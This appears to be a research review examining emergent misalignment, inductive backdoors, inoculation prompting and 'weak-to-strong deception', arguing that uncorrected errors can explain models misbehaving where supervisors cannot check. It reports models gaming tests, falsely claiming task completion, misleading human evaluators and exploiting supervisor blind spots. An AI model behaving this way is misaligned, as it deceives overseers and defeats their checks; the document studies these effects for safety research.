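Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data causes a general shift in behavior and a further shift tied to features of the training prompts. Good examples from other contexts reduce the general shift but do not necessarily reduce the shift tied to those features.

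A student with two weights makes this concrete. Let c be 1 if a prompt looks like code and 0 if it does not, and let the student's tendency to misbehave be

m = a + bc/3

The weight a affects every prompt, while b affects only code-like ones. Dividing by 3 makes the code cue less prominent than what all prompts share. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent on squared error runs until the student fits the labels, which are 1 for insecure code and 0 for good chat. The table compares the results with the rates for GPT-4o.

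| Training | Student, ordinary prompt | Student, code-like prompt | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 65% |
| Insecure code, then good chat | 0 | 0.1 | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code and good chat mixed | 0 | 1 | under 0.4% | 22.3% (at 20% insecure code) |

Only the ordering is comparable, since m is not a rate of misaligned answers. Training on insecure code alone brings the weights to a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, because gradient descent moves the more prominent weight further. Chat training then lowers a to 0, which removes nine-tenths of the bad behavior on code-like prompts. The rest stays no matter how many chat examples follow, because c is 0 in all of them, so b gets no gradient. In a real network, chat and code share more features, so more chat training might keep reducing the bad behavior.

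When the two kinds of data are mixed, the chat examples lower a, and the student can fit both kinds only by raising b to 3, which ties all of the bad behavior to the cue. Adding the good chat examples therefore increases the cue's own contribution, b/3, tenfold, from 0.1 after training on insecure code alone to 1 after training on the mixture.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in real models and explains it with a similar regression. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird, each starting with the name Michael and paired with an outdated bird name. The model then gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of unrelated questions that mentioned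 Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, paired with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. It remained low for questions that mentioned other people.

The same thing happened with harmful behavior, though the effect was smaller. The bad examples showed a model gaming the criteria for simple tasks, each under an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Training on these alone left the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction at 6.7%, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the examples were instead good answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate under the grading-script instruction was 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary instruction did not change.

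More training does not seem to explain such results. In a related experiment on hidden language preferences, the researchers trained on the bad examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the effect did not appear. The good examples seem to matter because nothing else in the data separates the task from the cue. Correct labels in one context may therefore worsen behavior in another, if that other context has bad labels of its own.

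### Cues that are hard to guess

Someone who knows a model was trained on insecure code can try code-like prompts, but the cue is not always easy to find. Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, which pairs the bad training examples with an instruction that calls for the bad behavior or makes it seem acceptable. The aim is for the model to associate the behavior with the instruction and behave normally when the instruction is absent.

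In one test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on data that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. They also gave the name in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters, and in response to some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Results varied widely between training runs. The responses to these similarly worded prompts resemble Matelsky and colleagues' finding that a training example's influence depends more on shared words than on shared meaning.

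Training on the model's own answers weakened the effect but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. Under the same instruction, it gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of general questions when it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them.

A cue can even be absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues call it *weird generalization* when narrow training changes behavior far outside its subject, as with the bird names. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2* and later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model sometimes adopted the goals of the murderous robot in the first film, which is set in that year. Neither the date nor the murderous goals had appeared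 in fine-tuning, so the connection must have come from what the model had learned about the films in pretraining.

One reader commented that the training goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognize. Betley and colleagues agreed that this made the result easier to predict, but noted that in another film in the series, the good robot protects its charge in 1984. A developer who knew the films well could therefore have expected the opposite outcome.

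### Bad behavior from good examples

In the code and recipe experiments, the bad contexts had received bad labels. Even entirely correct labels can produce misbehavior in a context they do not cover. Developers train a chat model on many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) argues that models also learn accidental links between a dataset's format and the behavior it teaches.

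Researchers traced several behaviors of Tülu 3, an open model, to its public training data. In about 250 of the training examples, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer correctly rejects the premise. The finished model also rejected true premises in the same format, denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The training data had too few correctly answered questions about real inventions in this format.

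Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training new models with different amounts of each kind of example. Removing some of the rejections reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions with true premises and correct answers. All the models kept the intended skill, still rejecting more than 90% of false premises. The invention questions came from a larger dataset that also taught the model to push back against users in other ways. Leaving out the rest of that dataset lowered the rate of false denials too.

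Later training did not reliably remove links of this kind. One of the mathematics datasets contained many problems written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many solutions that called a Python package. Tülu 3 had no access to that package but sometimes invented its output. Adding LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning made the model do this about 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For other habits, later training sometimes strengthened the link and sometimes weakened it, with no clear pattern.

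Commercial models show similar behavior, but the cause is less certain because their training data is not public. In 20 trials of each wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A test that used only one wording would misrepresent the model's arithmetic.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, show that the resulting behavior can be harmful as well as odd. They fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was right, such as research data that others might need to reproduce a result. They then asked the models about data that called for privacy, such as app users' personal information. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% after it. Similar training on choosing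 farm animals by sex led to misaligned answers about gender equality among people. Scores on general alignment tests barely changed.

The kernel may explain this, because the models already represented the research questions and the privacy questions very similarly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues made the representations of the training questions less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most cases. The models also fitted the training data somewhat less well, so part of the improvement may come from weaker learning. The experiment was also designed to produce the effect, since a language model wrote the training and test questions in matching pairs. But the researchers found a smaller effect with 391 examples selected from an existing public dataset.

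A supervisor who checked only the research questions would have found nothing wrong with these models. They behaved well where they had good examples and worse in a context where they had none, without any bad labels or any model of the supervisor. However, the bad answers came from the research examples, which taught a habit that was wrong elsewhere, rather than from the missing privacy labels.

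Correct examples fixed the problem only when they came from the affected context. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the misaligned privacy answers, whereas 50 good answers to privacy questions returned the rate to about its original level. A developer therefore has to know which context needs correction, and this is hard to predict. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models toward each of 24 traits and measured how the others changed. The results of the same training on other models were a better guide to the changes from supervised fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.71) than forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 (at most about 0.35).

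## A test case: the weak-to-strong deception score

In the experiments with code and fish recipes, a cue in the prompt separated good behavior from bad. In selective misbehavior, the boundary is instead between what the supervisor can judge and what it can't. Yang and colleagues looked for this boundary by training strong student models on a weak supervisor's judgments and adding a goal that conflicted with those judgments. The students then lost some correct answers to questions that a strong model could answer correctly but the supervisor did not. The researchers call this *weak-to-strong deception* and suspect that strong models exploit gaps in their supervisors' knowledge. But a short calculation shows that a student could lose the same kind of answers without using any information about its supervisor.

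### Measuring what a student gives up

The task was to judge which of two replies to a request is less harmful. Let p be the probability a student gives to the right reply and w the probability its supervisor gives to it. A model answers correctly if it gives the right reply a probability of at least 0.5.

Yang and colleagues divided 12,000 examples into three equal sets. They used the first to train the supervisor on true labels, had the supervisor label the second for the student, and kept the third for testing. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger models from the OPT family. Each student went through three versions of the training:

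- **No conflict.** The student learned only from the supervisor's soft labels.
- **Explicit conflict.** Whenever the student preferred the harmful reply to a training request, an extra loss term pushed it further in that direction. This term had a weight of 0.5.
- **Implicit conflict.** The student also trained on 4,000 examples with true labels for helpfulness. The two goals can conflict because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may be the harmful one.

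The *conflict tax* is the performance on harmlessness that a student loses because of the other goal. In the experiments, it consists of the test questions that a student gets right after training without a conflict but wrong after training with one.

To sort these lost answers, Yang and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave the right reply a probability of at least 0.75. They did not apply this test to the student itself. They applied it to another copy of the strong model, which they had trained on true labels. The *deception score* is then

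score = (lost answers that the strong model knows and the supervisor doesn't) / (all lost answers)

If a conflict costs a student 200 right answers, for example, and 60 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.3.

The interpretation of the score depends on the order in which an acceptable student would give up its answers:

| | Supervisor knows | Supervisor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model knows | third | last |
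| Strong model doesn't know | second | first |

Yang and colleagues reason that a student should first sacrifice answers that neither model knows, then answers whose loss the supervisor could notice. Answers that only the strong model knows should go last, because they are the main benefit of using a stronger student and the supervisor can't detect their loss.

### The case for deception

Nearly all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores rose with stronger students and weaker supervisors. The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the threshold for knowledge to 0.70, 0.80 or 0.85.

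The effect also appeared in models trained with DPO or a related method, SimPO. These students received only the supervisor's choice between two replies, not how confident it was. The tests also included Mistral-7B and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between scores mean little, but scores rose with the capability gap across many pairs of models.

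Yang and colleagues count any positive score as deception because they expect no losses in the last group. They suggest that soft labels reveal the supervisor's uncertainty, which lets the student give up the uncertain answers first. When deception also appeared with hard labels, they inferred that a student could estimate the supervisor's knowledge from which of its labels were correct.

They considered a simpler explanation for the rise in scores. A stronger model knows the answers to more questions that its supervisor can't answer, so more of the losses would fall on those questions by chance. With the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, they compared the growth of the deception score with the growth of those questions as a share of all test questions. The score grew faster, particularly under explicit conflict. They concluded that the scores rose probably mainly because stronger models tend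 to deceive more.

Yang and colleagues are more cautious about training without a conflicting goal. They compared students trained on the supervisor's labels with strong models trained on true labels, and looked at the answers that only the latter got right. Again, a larger share of these answers fell in the suspicious region as the capability gap grew. But they acknowledge that the supervisor's wrong labels could produce this result, because a stronger model could otherwise have known more of the answers that the supervisor got wrong. They could not separate this effect from active deception, so they based their main argument on the experiments with conflicting goals.

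Those experiments have a similar ambiguity. They count a question as unknown to the supervisor whenever w is below 0.75, which includes questions on which the supervisor is confidently wrong. Ordinary training also would not produce the order expected of an acceptable student. A confident correct label protects the student's answer more strongly than a hesitant one, so answers that both models know should be harder to lose than answers that only the strong model knows.

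The student may also have little confidence in an answer that is supposedly within the strong model's knowledge. In the paper's case study, a user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. GPT-2, the supervisor, gave the safe reply a score of 0.43, and a copy of Mistral-7B trained on true labels gave it 0.99. The Mistral student trained on GPT-2's labels gave it only 0.53 without a conflict, and 0.30 after also training on helpfulness.

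On the logit scale, this is a drop from 0.12 to −0.85. The same drop would take an answer from 0.90 to about 0.77, which is still correct. A conflicting goal that lowered every answer's logit equally would therefore overturn mainly the correct answers students were least confident in. If students are least confident on the same inputs as their supervisors, those answers would be concentrated in the blind spot.

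### What the explicit conflict does to one answer

We can make this precise for the explicit conflict, although the following calculation is not in the paper. The supervisor's soft label contributes p − w to the gradient on the student's logit. When the student is wrong, the extra term acts like a label of 0 with weight a, so it contributes ap. The full gradient is therefore

p − w, when p is at least 0.5

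(p − w) + ap, when p is below 0.5

Yang and colleagues set a to 0.5 in their main experiments. With this setting, the gradient for p below 0.5 is 1.5p − w, which is zero at p = w/1.5. If w is below 0.75, this point is below 0.5 and is therefore a stable wrong answer. If w is 0.75 or more, the supervisor's label is strong enough to push the student out of any wrong answer.

The table shows where repeated training on one example would leave the student.

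| Supervisor's w | Without conflict | With conflict, starting from a right answer | With conflict, starting from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30, wrong | 0.20, wrong | 0.20, wrong |
| 0.6 | 0.60, right | 0.60, right | 0.40, wrong |
| 0.7 | 0.70, right | 0.70, right | 0.47, wrong |
| 0.8 | 0.80, right | 0.80, right | 0.80, right |
| 0.9 | 0.90, right | 0.90, right | 0.90, right |

The conflict can turn a right answer wrong only when w is between 0.5 and 0.75. The student is wrong with or without the conflict below that range, and right above it. The paper also uses 0.75 as its threshold for what the supervisor knows, so every answer lost to the conflict in this calculation counts as unknown to the supervisor. The deception score is therefore the share of these lost answers that the strong model knows.

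This share should rise with the strength of the student, since a stronger model can correctly answer more of the questions its supervisor is unsure about. It should probably fall as the supervisor improves, because the questions a better supervisor is still unsure about are likely to be harder for the student too. Yang and colleagues found both trends.

The calculation also changes what the paper's growth comparison means. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know half of the test questions, and the losses are spread evenly over that half. If one strong model knows 20% of these questions and another knows 60%, the suspicious region grows from 10% to 30% of the whole test set. The score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, twice the region's growth in percentage points, even though losses are no more frequent in the region than in the rest of that half.

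The score and the region both triple in this example, so it would not explain a score that grew by a larger factor than the region. A stronger student might also fit the supervisor's confident labels better and lose fewer answers elsewhere, which would raise the score further. To rule out this kind of explanation, the score's growth would need to be compared with growth in the region's share of the questions the supervisor doesn't know, instead of its share of all questions.

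A student trained on soft labels learns to reproduce its supervisor's confidence because the loss penalizes deviations from it. In that limited sense, the student represents the supervisor. But the calculation doesn't use this representation to select where the student makes mistakes. The gradient from the labels opposes mistakes less strongly where w is lower, and gradient descent settles where the opposing gradients balance.

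Missing correction only partly explains the errors. The extra term uses the true answer to reward the student for being wrong, so it acts as a systematically bad label on every training question the student gets wrong. The supervisor's labels determine which of the resulting errors remain.

### How far the calculation reaches

Yang and colleagues measured their scores on new questions, whereas the calculation describes training examples. They also trained for a single pass of about 125 updates on batches of 32 examples, so no individual answer would have had time to settle at w/1.5. But the threshold matters even for a single step. When p is just below 0.5, the gradient raises it if w is above 0.75 and lowers it otherwise, and the kernel then spreads that change to similar questions.

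For the result to hold on new questions, a student's confidence there should roughly follow what its supervisor's would have been. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a related result about calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If D is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, then

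difference in calibration error ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−D))

With D = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor therefore takes on much of the supervisor's calibration error. This holds on average, but it doesn't guarantee that p follows w on any particular question. In experiments on the same harmlessness data, Yao and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be worse calibrated, so the match may be loosest for the strong students with the highest deception scores.

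The two thresholds agree only by coincidence of the settings. For other weights, a wrong answer is stable when w is below (1 + a)/2. With a = 0.25, that limit would be 0.625, while the paper's threshold for knowledge would still be 0.75. The newly lost answers would all still count as unknown to the supervisor, but they would come from a narrower range.

The implicit conflict has no term that applies only when the student is wrong, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose training on helpfulness adds a constant push of size c toward the harmful reply. The student then settles where p − w + c = 0, or p = w − c. This changes its answer from right to wrong when w is between 0.5 and 0.5 + c. With c = 0.1, a label of 0.55 leaves the student wrong at 0.45, while a label of 0.9 leaves it right at 0.8. A real push would vary between questions, but it would still flip the answers with w just above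 0.5 first.

Hard labels are a greater difficulty. With SimPO, a correct label on a single example always pushes harder toward the right reply than the half-weight conflict term pushes against it, so training on that example alone cannot make a wrong answer stable. Any stable wrong answer must come from noisy labels on similar questions.

Suppose a student can't distinguish the questions in a group, and its supervisor labels a fraction q of them correctly. When the student leans very slightly toward the wrong reply, a correct label, an incorrect label and the conflict term push with relative strengths of 1, 1 and 0.5. The average push toward the wrong reply is

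(1 − q) + 0.5 − q = 1.5 − 2q

This is positive when q is below 0.75, which is the same threshold as before. A group with q between 0.5 and 0.75 would end up right without the conflict but can stay wrong with it. But here the threshold applies to the accuracy of the labels on a group of questions, while Yang and colleagues sorted questions by the supervisor's confidence on each one. The two thresholds match only to the extent that confidence is a good guide to accuracy. This is doubtful under SimPO, because the "confidence" is computed from the difference between the two replies' average log-probabilities per token. A difference of about 1.1 gives a confidence of 0.75, regardless of how accurate the model is at that level.

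Yang and colleagues tried a conflict weight of 0.25 with hard labels, and the deception scores fell. A weaker conflict should make fewer wrong answers stable, but that alone needn't lower the score, which is a share of the losses rather than a count. A weaker conflict also confines the losses to answers on which the supervisor is close to guessing, so the score would fall if strong models knew fewer of those answers. The result therefore fits the uncorrected-error account but isn't a sharp test of it. It also fits the strategic account if a smaller reward for misbehaving gives a student less reason to seek out the blind spot.

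### Removing the supervisor's doubtful labels

If a student model learns where its supervisor is weak from the supervisor's mistakes, then removing those mistakes from the training data should lower the deception score. Yang and colleagues tested this under the implicit conflict. They removed every training example on which the supervisor gave the right reply a probability below 0.75, which left only labels that were both correct and confident. They also reduced the number of helpfulness examples to match.

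The deception scores did not improve. Yang and colleagues suggest that student models may have some deeper way of detecting what a supervisor knows, perhaps from the number of examples it provides on each subject.

The failure is less surprising if nothing was already correcting the student in the blind spot. The filter removes the weak labels there without adding new ones, so the supervisor's examples can now affect those questions only through the kernel, while the helpfulness examples still push in the opposite direction. The score could still change, because the filter also removes wrong labels that did harm. But this explains why better labels on questions the supervisor already knows might leave the blind spot unprotected. The result is also evidence against the strategy the filter was meant to block as the explanation for the failure, since the student no longer saw any of the supervisor's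 mistakes.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured what such a filter removes. They had a small model answer each math question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers agreed often enough. As they made the filter stricter, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Questions about counting and probability fell from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%. The students improved up to a certain filter strictness, then got worse.

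Shi and colleagues then had the trained student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training data. With Llama 3 70B as the student, the filter alone had raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.2% to 80.3%, and this second step raised it to 81.5%. The additional gain is small, and the experiment did not involve harmlessness or a conflicting goal, but it suggests that even imperfect labels on hard questions can be more useful than none.

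Yang and colleagues also tried giving doubtful labels less weight instead of removing them, by multiplying the loss on each example by |2w − 1|. This had little effect, and under the uncorrected-error account it could even cause more errors. A label of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.2, so a constant push c toward the harmful reply moves the student to 0.6 − 5c. With c = 0.05, the student ends at 0.35 instead of 0.55 and changes from right to wrong. A label of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, so the student ends at about 0.84 instead of 0.85.

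### Adding an intermediate supervisor

Yang and colleagues lowered the deception score by having the weak model supervise an intermediate model, which then supervised Mistral-7B. They introduced the conflicting goal only in this last stage. The score was lower than with direct supervision for every intermediate model they tried, but it remained well above zero. Mistral's accuracy also improved.

The researchers used the original weak model throughout to decide which answers counted as unknown. The score would have fallen automatically if they had switched to the intermediate model, which has a smaller blind spot. The reduction therefore reflects a change in which answers Mistral lost.

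Yang and colleagues explain that the intermediate model can correctly answer some questions that the original supervisor can't, which makes it harder for the student to deceive it about them. This ability also lets it label those questions more firmly and accurately. If it raises w from 0.55 to 0.8, for example, a constant push of 0.1 toward the harmful reply no longer overturns the answer. The intermediate model is useful as a partial remedy, but both accounts predict the improvement, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

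### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, by Osooli, Batool and colleagues, uses a narrower measure of *blind-spot deception*, the share of a student's errors on which the student is confidently wrong and its supervisor is uncertain. In the main results, the student is confidently wrong if it gives the right reply a probability below 0.25, and the supervisor is uncertain if it gives that reply a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

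This excludes questions on which the supervisor is confidently wrong, which Yang and colleagues counted as unknown. It also doesn't require a strong model trained on true labels, or a second student trained without a conflict. But the measure no longer shows whether the strong model could have known the answer, or whether anything caused the student to lose it.

The experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as supervisor and one with 8 billion as student, on two datasets of paired replies, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The supervisor learned either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The student learned from the supervisor's choices, either by SFT or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This gave four pipelines for each dataset.

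| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF: student variance | PKU-SafeRLHF: blind-spot score | HH-RLHF: student variance | HH-RLHF: blind-spot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| SFT | RLAIF | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 0.088 | 0.457 | 0.050 | 0.073 |

For each dataset and kind of supervisor, the score was higher when the student learned by reinforcement learning. The effect of the supervisor's training reversed between datasets. Among the RLAIF students, the one with the RLHF supervisor had the higher score on the first dataset and the lower score on the second.

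Osooli and colleagues call the variance of the student's confidence the strongest empirical predictor of deception in their settings. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot score across the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. The covariance between student and supervisor had a weaker correlation of 0.60.

The eight settings share two datasets and one pair of models, so they are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers present the correlations as exploratory. The numbers reported for the most extreme setting are also inconsistent. On 898 of the 5,000 test questions, the student answered wrong and gave the right reply a probability below 0.2. These errors alone imply a standard deviation in confidence of at least about 0.13, but the paper reports 0.117.

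The correlation may also be partly due to how the researchers calculated the variance. They had the supervisor label the same pairs three times and measured how much the student's confidence in the supervisor's preferred reply varied. If the supervisor's preference flips between trials, a confidence of c becomes 1 − c. When the two preferences are equally common, the variance is (c − 0.5)², which is 0.16 when c is 0.9 but only 0.01 when c is 0.6. So the variance is largest when the student is confident and the supervisor's labels are unstable. The blind-spot score counts nearly the same cases, with the added condition that the student is wrong.

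A high variance could still be a useful warning, because a developer can calculate it without true labels. Osooli and colleagues have not shown that reducing the variance makes students safer, and they do not treat their measure as proof of strategic intent. A student would be confident where its supervisor's labels are unstable whether it had memorized the supervisor's random labels or learned where the supervisor is easy to fool.

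## Is missing correction enough to explain selective misbehavior?

A high deception score can arise even if the student uses no information about its supervisor. The reasoning behind that result applies to other cases of selective misbehavior too. It has three premises:

1. In the blind spot, labels and rewards do not favor good behavior.
2. Bad behavior is already present there, or something else pushes it in.
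3. On checked inputs, correction removes the bad behavior.

If all three are true, the student will behave well where its supervisor can judge its behavior and badly where the supervisor can't, even if the student has no representation of the supervisor.

### A thousand inputs

Suppose a supervisor can check 600 of 1,000 inputs, and the other 400 are its blind spot. Before training, the student behaves badly on 20% of each group, giving 120 bad answers on the checked inputs and 80 in the blind spot. Training cuts the rate on checked inputs to 2%, leaving 12 bad answers there, and changes nothing in the blind spot. The blind spot now accounts for 87% of the 92 remaining bad answers, up from 40% before training. Someone who saw only the trained student might think it had learned where to misbehave.

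The table shows how the result depends on what happens in the blind spot. In every row, 12 bad answers remain on checked inputs.

| Change in the blind spot | Bad rate there | Bad answers there | Share of all bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction spreads fully | 2% | 8 | 40% |
| Correction spreads partly | 10% | 40 | 77% |
| None | 20% | 80 | 87% |
| Behavior gets worse | 30% | 120 | 91% |

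The share of errors in the blind spot is nearly the same whether the student's behavior there stayed the same or got much worse. It also doesn't measure how much misbehavior there is. If the student starts with a bad rate of 1% and training cuts this to 0.1% on checked inputs, the share is again 87%, but we would expect only 4 bad answers in the blind spot. Missing correction easily explains why errors are concentrated in the blind spot, but a large number of errors there needs another explanation.

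### Do labels in the blind spot favor good behavior?

A supervisor that can't detect a mistake rewards it as much as a right answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this for reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, provides the reward. The training objective depends only on how often the model's answers pass the check, whether or not they are correct.

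Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests 10% of the time, and a failing program 60% of the time. If training eliminates the failing programs and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, 75% of the model's programs will be correct and 25% will be wrong but pass. The model is much more accurate than before, but the tests can't detect any of its remaining errors, and these undetectable errors are 2.5 times as common.

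One objection is that supervisors' labels on hard inputs usually carry some information, and accurate rewards on a fifth of the questions can be enough for most of the improvement. But an input with an informative label is at least partly checked, so this objection makes the blind spot smaller without changing what happens in the rest of it. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) prove, under formal assumptions, that if a supervisor sees only a model's text, and honest and fabricated answers look identical to the supervisor, no learning algorithm optimizing the supervisor's reward can converge to honesty. In their experiments, the model's uncertainty about each token predicted accuracy better than the text did, so a supervisor that could see this uncertainty would have a smaller blind spot.

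The argument has a more serious problem if the labels favor bad behavior, because the student then learns its errors from the labels. Gupta and Joshi note that a model can learn to trigger a checker's errors only if those errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the answer.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

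### Where does the bad behavior come from?

The second premise is the weakest, because unchecked behavior is often good and stays good if nothing disturbs it. Goel and colleagues found good behavior on many questions that the supervisors got wrong.

Supervisors tend to fail on hard inputs, and so do students, so a blind spot isn't a random sample of inputs. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Neither model had a good solution to offer, and both often misbehaved instead of admitting that. Training can also cause bad behavior in the blind spot, for example through a conflicting goal or harmless examples that weaken refusals.

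This reply saves the premise but makes missing correction only part of the explanation. It also matters what kind of bad behavior there is. A student that lacks knowledge will make scattered mistakes, whereas one that consistently favors a particular goal in the blind spot must have acquired that tendency somewhere. (The counting argument doesn't explain where.)

### Does correction stop at the edge of the blind spot?

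The third premise covers only checked inputs, but the conclusion also requires that correction not spread too far beyond them. Training on good chat examples removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment on code-like prompts. If correction always spread this well, there would be little selective misbehavior.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show that spread can suppress or amplify errors that a grader accepts. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of accepted errors per problem fixed.

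Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterward, this share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. The model rarely gave that answer to the other 63 problems, but the grader penalized it when it did. Because all the problems shared the same weights, these penalties also made the answer less likely on the problem where it was accepted. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it was never penalized, and the share averaged 16.0% after training. Individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so this isn't clear evidence of an increase. At three times the learning rate, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the error made almost no difference.

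Correction can therefore reach an error in the blind spot if the model makes the same error elsewhere and the supervisor rejects it there, but not if the error occurs only in the blind spot. A KL penalty can also preserve errors in the blind spot. In the condition where spread had helped, a strong penalty kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level and lowered final accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

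The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers during its earlier training. The experiment shows how the mechanism works, but not how far correction spreads in a large language model.

### What the strategic account adds

The three premises show that missing correction can produce selective misbehavior, given some source of bad behavior, but not that it did so in a particular model. Suppose the student in the first example ends with 110 bad answers in the blind spot instead of 80. The original errors could account for 80 of them, but something else must have added the other 30. That could be a strategy, a badly designed reward or interference from other training.

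The strategic account predicts a high error rate in the blind spot. It also predicts that the boundary between good and bad behavior depends on what the student believes its supervisor can judge. If that belief changes, the boundary should move, even if the supervisor provides no new labels.

Five controls could help distinguish the accounts. The table assumes that nothing else pushes bad behavior into the blind spot.

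| Control | Uncorrected-error account | Strategic account |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the model before training | Errors in the blind spot stay near their starting rate | Errors may increase, even where the model used to behave well |
| Withhold labels at random from inputs the supervisor could judge | Errors remain if correction doesn't spread there | Good behavior, because the supervisor could notice a lapse |
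| Exchange supervisors with different blind spots | Existing errors remain wherever the new supervisor can't correct them | Bad behavior moves into the new blind spot |
| Match difficulty and student confidence | The blind spot is no worse than similar unlabeled inputs | The blind spot is still worse |
| Change the student's belief about the supervisor's competence, without new labels | No systematic change | Bad behavior moves to wherever the student thinks the supervisor can't judge |

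### Before and after training

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the uncorrected-error account. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 Python tasks, rewarding one copy of each model for passing the original tests, about three per task, and another copy for passing a different set of about 105 tests per task.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model and recorded how often a program passed the original tests but failed the larger set. In the main model, this rate predicted on which tasks such programs would earn rewards during training (rank correlation 0.80). They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2% late, so the model didn't noticeably learn to produce more of them.

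Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Some of the others had failed only because the larger set of tests was faulty. Among programs that passed the original tests, 9 of 11 recurring wrong outputs were at least as common before training as after it. Zhang concludes that the weak tests left existing errors uncorrected and did not teach new ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give a different result.

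Errors can rise above their starting level. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After the model's training, 71% and 76% of evaluators in two question-answering experiments made more mistakes, as did 90% in a programming experiment. The question-answering evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so spending less time on the task doesn't explain their extra mistakes. Errors that training left uncorrected can't explain the increase either, but a reward for convincing answers can, whether or not the model represents its evaluators.

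### Withholding labels and exchanging supervisors

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have withheld labels from inputs a supervisor could judge and compared the resulting behavior with that in a real blind spot. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used a related design, in which language models judged a student's answers and sometimes rejected correct ones. The student could learn to refuse the kinds of questions where this happened.

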